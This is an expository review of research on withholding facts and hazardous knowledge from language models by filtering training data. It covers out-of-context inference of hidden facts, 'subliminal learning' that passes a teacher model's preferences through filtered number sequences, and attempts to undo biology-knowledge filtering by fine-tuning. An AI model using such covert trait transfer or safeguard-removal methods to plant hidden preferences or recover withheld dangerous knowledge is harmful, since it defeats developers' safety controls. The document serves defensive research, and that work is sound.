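A local guardian is normally a model with downloadable weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures such a model's lag as the time since the best publicly available closed model reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

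Most local guardians are much further behind than that. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would need about 550 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A hospital with its own servers might be able to run it, but someone with a laptop has to use a model closer in size to Llama 3.1 (8B) or Privacy Filter.

General benchmark scores are also only a rough guide to what a reader can infer. In Wen and Li's test on masked interviews, the downloadable Kimi K3 identified more people than any closed model. But Raschka notes that companies may have stronger unreleased models. A company may also store the messages it receives. If it keeps one for a year and closed models continue to improve, a guardian that was three months behind when it sent the message will be fifteen months behind the model that reads it.

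Users ask the cloud model because of this same gap. If a local model can answer a request well enough, the user doesn't need to send it, and the guardian has nothing to predict. PAPILLON sends a version of every request to the cloud. A guardian that sent only the requests it couldn't handle would expose less, provided it could identify them.

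## Facts withheld from a model's training data

A developer can try to keep a language model ignorant of a fact by filtering it out of the training data. The filter normally judges each document separately, so it will let through documents that reveal nothing on their own, even if a model trained on all of them could infer the fact.

### An unnamed city

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, were the first to show that a model can combine such documents during training. They *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5, that is, they trained the finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. Each example gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a code name, such as City 50337. The code names stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so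 that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

In one example, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. Paris and London are both within 100 km of that distance from Sydney, so this example isn't enough to distinguish them. The distance to Cairo would be enough, because Paris is about 300 km closer to Cairo than London is. A person with a globe could draw a circle around each known city at the given distance and look for the point where the circles cross.

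After training the model on about 5,000 examples for each place, the researchers asked it which city a code name stood for. The prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When the researchers asked about a typical local food and offered foods from neighboring countries as alternatives, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

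A guardian might have checked these documents before training by putting them in a prompt and asking a model to name the city. Treutlein and colleagues tried this with up to 200 examples, and GPT-3.5 failed. A guardian relying on that result would have wrongly concluded that the documents were safe to train on. A model that could reason in writing might have done better, but they didn't test that.

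### Coins, functions and a stronger model

In another task, the model saw individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. One flip of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives, on average, about 0.04 bits of evidence that its bias isn't 70%, which is so little that no filter would delete a document for it. But a hundred flips give nearly 4 bits, which favors 80% over 70% by about 13 to 1. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but from the probabilities they gave to the two biases, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.

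GPT-3.5 was also trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. It could write definitions for most of them, such as $x + 14$, and find the input from an output, but it struggled with more complex formulas. In a logic task, it was trained on whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even, and it gave the correct hidden values an average probability of 80%.

The model did worst when the examples mixed two functions and named neither. Its answers were poor, though better than chance. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a name, even a meaningless one, may help a model store what it infers.

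GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. On three of these, it was no better at predicting the training examples, so the improvement was in inference. This suggests that withholding facts from training data may be less effective at hiding them from stronger models, although OpenAI doesn't disclose how the two models differ.

The results varied a lot between runs and depended on the wording of the questions. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. They also made the task easier by supplying thousands of examples about each hidden fact, whereas real clues are scattered among unrelated text.

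### Newer tests

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. They then gave it sample answers in one chatbot's style and asked it to name the chatbot. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin, which answers everything in German. It couldn't reliably identify Albatross, which always answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly, or Axolotl, which uses words that start with a vowel. It was less likely to name Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's answers than before.

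Models can also learn general descriptions that no training example contains. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and could then describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that began to act as if it lived in the 19th century after researchers trained it to give bird names from that century.

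Current models are bad at combining facts from their training data without writing out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names, the models were right at least 94% of the time on chains of up to three steps. When they had to recall the facts from training, they were right 37% to 64% of the time on two steps and at most 12% on four or more, although they knew every fact in the chain. Twelve other models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same sharp drop on artificial networks of facts, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

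This helps a guardian when the withheld fact can be inferred only from a long chain of other facts. But in ordinary use a model can write down each fact as it recalls it, which keeps the earlier steps in its context.

### Deleting a sentence or every mention

The simplest filter deletes the sentences that state the fact. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested how well this works for 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. They took a small model trained on English, continued its training on Persian text, and removed different sentences from that text. They then gave it five possible answers to each question in Persian:

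| Persian text used in training | Text removed | Right answers | Right answers on facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | none | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| No sentences with both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| No sentences with the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Random unrelated sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 30.1% |
| No Persian text | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |

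The last column is the best test of the filter, because the model is unlikely to have carried these facts over from English. Deleting the sentences that linked a subject to its answer, such as Einstein to Princeton, lowered the model's score no more than deleting unrelated text. The score fell to that of a model trained on no Persian text only when the filter deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the facts from passages that mention the subject in one sentence and the answer in another.

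The stricter filter removed 14 times as much text, about 5 billion tokens, to hide 500 facts. The model could still learn a hidden fact from text in the other language. When it answered a question correctly in English, it also answered correctly in Persian 39.9% of the time, even though the subject's name never appeared in Persian in its training data. The model has only 572 million parameters, and Oji and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for larger models.

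*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) goes further and replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the training data, so the model has no names to attach facts to. Other software replaces the real names in each question and restores them in the answer. A model could still learn facts about a placeholder that always stood for the same city, as happened with City 50337. This approach removes harmless knowledge about named people and places along with the secrets, so it suits a model that will get its facts from documents in the prompt.

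### A preference passed on through numbers

A filter can also miss information that has no visible connection to the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a *teacher* model to love cats, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators. After they fine-tuned a *student* model on the remaining outputs, it named cats as its favorite animal more often than before.

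The teacher and the student normally start as copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference generally didn't pass between models with different starting points. A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start with, and suppose that training has moved the teacher's weights slightly, to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. The student then takes one small training step to bring its outputs on some text closer to the teacher's. If the matrix $J$ describes how small changes in the weights affect those outputs, and the student minimizes the squared difference, its step is proportional to $J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

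$$\Delta \cdot \left(J^\top J \Delta\right) = \lVert J \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher's weights, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, $\Delta$ no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the argument fails. The calculation also covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

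Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them, but it depended on the *rank*, which sets the size of these matrices. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% at rank 32, but in only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they tested the model without the standard opening instructions used in training, with wolves coming up in 12.9% of answers at rank 32.

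They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behavior. Their results support this for the downloadable models they tested. But developers can't ignore the effect, because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services. Cloud and colleagues also got stronger and more consistent results through OpenAI's service, whose training method is secret.

Nief and colleagues also describe a possible defense. Other researchers had traced the effect to the few numbers where the teacher and the student would have made different predictions, and the effect vanished when the student's training skipped those numbers. They look like any other numbers, so a guardian would need to run both models to find them.

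*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that favorable attitudes toward Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Stalin can pass between different model families through normal-looking text. This probably works differently, because the wording of ordinary sentences can express an attitude, and any model could learn from that.

In all of these experiments, the student picked up a preference or an attitude. The experiments don't show that it could learn a particular name or date from a list of numbers.

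### A filter for a dangerous subject

Filtering has worked much better for a whole field of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld a dangerous area of biology from models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They measured the models' knowledge of that area with questions on related but harmless knowledge.

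Their filter has two stages. The first looks for words from a list that a larger language model compiled from documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these words to need further review. A small classifier then selects which of the others to delete. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. For their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word list flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total.

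The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the withheld subject, they scored at chance when they had to rate each answer separately. A model can get 46% on the original multiple-choice test without knowing the subject by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

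O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the protection by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models withstood this far better than models that had learned the subject and then had that knowledge suppressed. Earlier suppression methods often failed within a few hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much, about one part in 1,800 of the original training. They expect collecting suitable text to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computing cost.

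However, the filtered models could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it. They did well on 1,000 questions that the researchers wrote from scientific abstracts when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool might find such a text itself, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search, so the model would add little. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the subject, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defenses withstood further training combined with a supplied text.

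The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the subject. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Why one fact can be harder to withhold than a subject

A model needs about 10 bits of information to pick one city out of a thousand. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to connect a code name to what it knew, and a few distances to other cities contain enough information for that. A specialist subject, by contrast, consists of thousands of facts, many of them results of experiments that nobody could work out from general text. A model that infers one of these facts still lacks most of the others.

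Documents about a subject also share its vocabulary, so a word list can find them. But the clues to a single fact may have no words in common. None of the statements giving a distance to City 50337 contains the word "Paris", much as no single census table contained a resident's full record. Finding such clues with a filter requires already knowing how they fit together.

The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Treutlein and colleagues gave concentrated clues to a model that had already been trained on a broad range of text, while O'Brien and colleagues withheld the subject from the start of training. Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment is closer to a test of single facts in ordinary text, and deleting only the explicit statements did little there too.

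O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. A model doesn't need any particular fact to be rude, and it can learn rudeness from almost anywhere in its training data.

A subject may also become harder to withhold as models improve. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents. Their filter therefore blanks out individual words and phrases, and they used it to remove medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they deleted whole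 documents instead, the largest model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power.

Both methods worked better on larger models, which seems to contradict the idea that facts are harder to hide from a more capable model. This is probably because larger models learn more medicine from unfiltered data, while filtered data gives them little to learn it from. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse for models much larger than theirs, which might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

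The filter was a model about one eighth the size of the largest model whose training data it filtered. But it learned what counts as medical from larger models, including Anthropic's Claude, that were far more capable than any model in the experiment. Rathi and Radford note that models with such an advantage get harder to find as the trained model grows. A developer training the most capable model so far has no stronger model to label the data.
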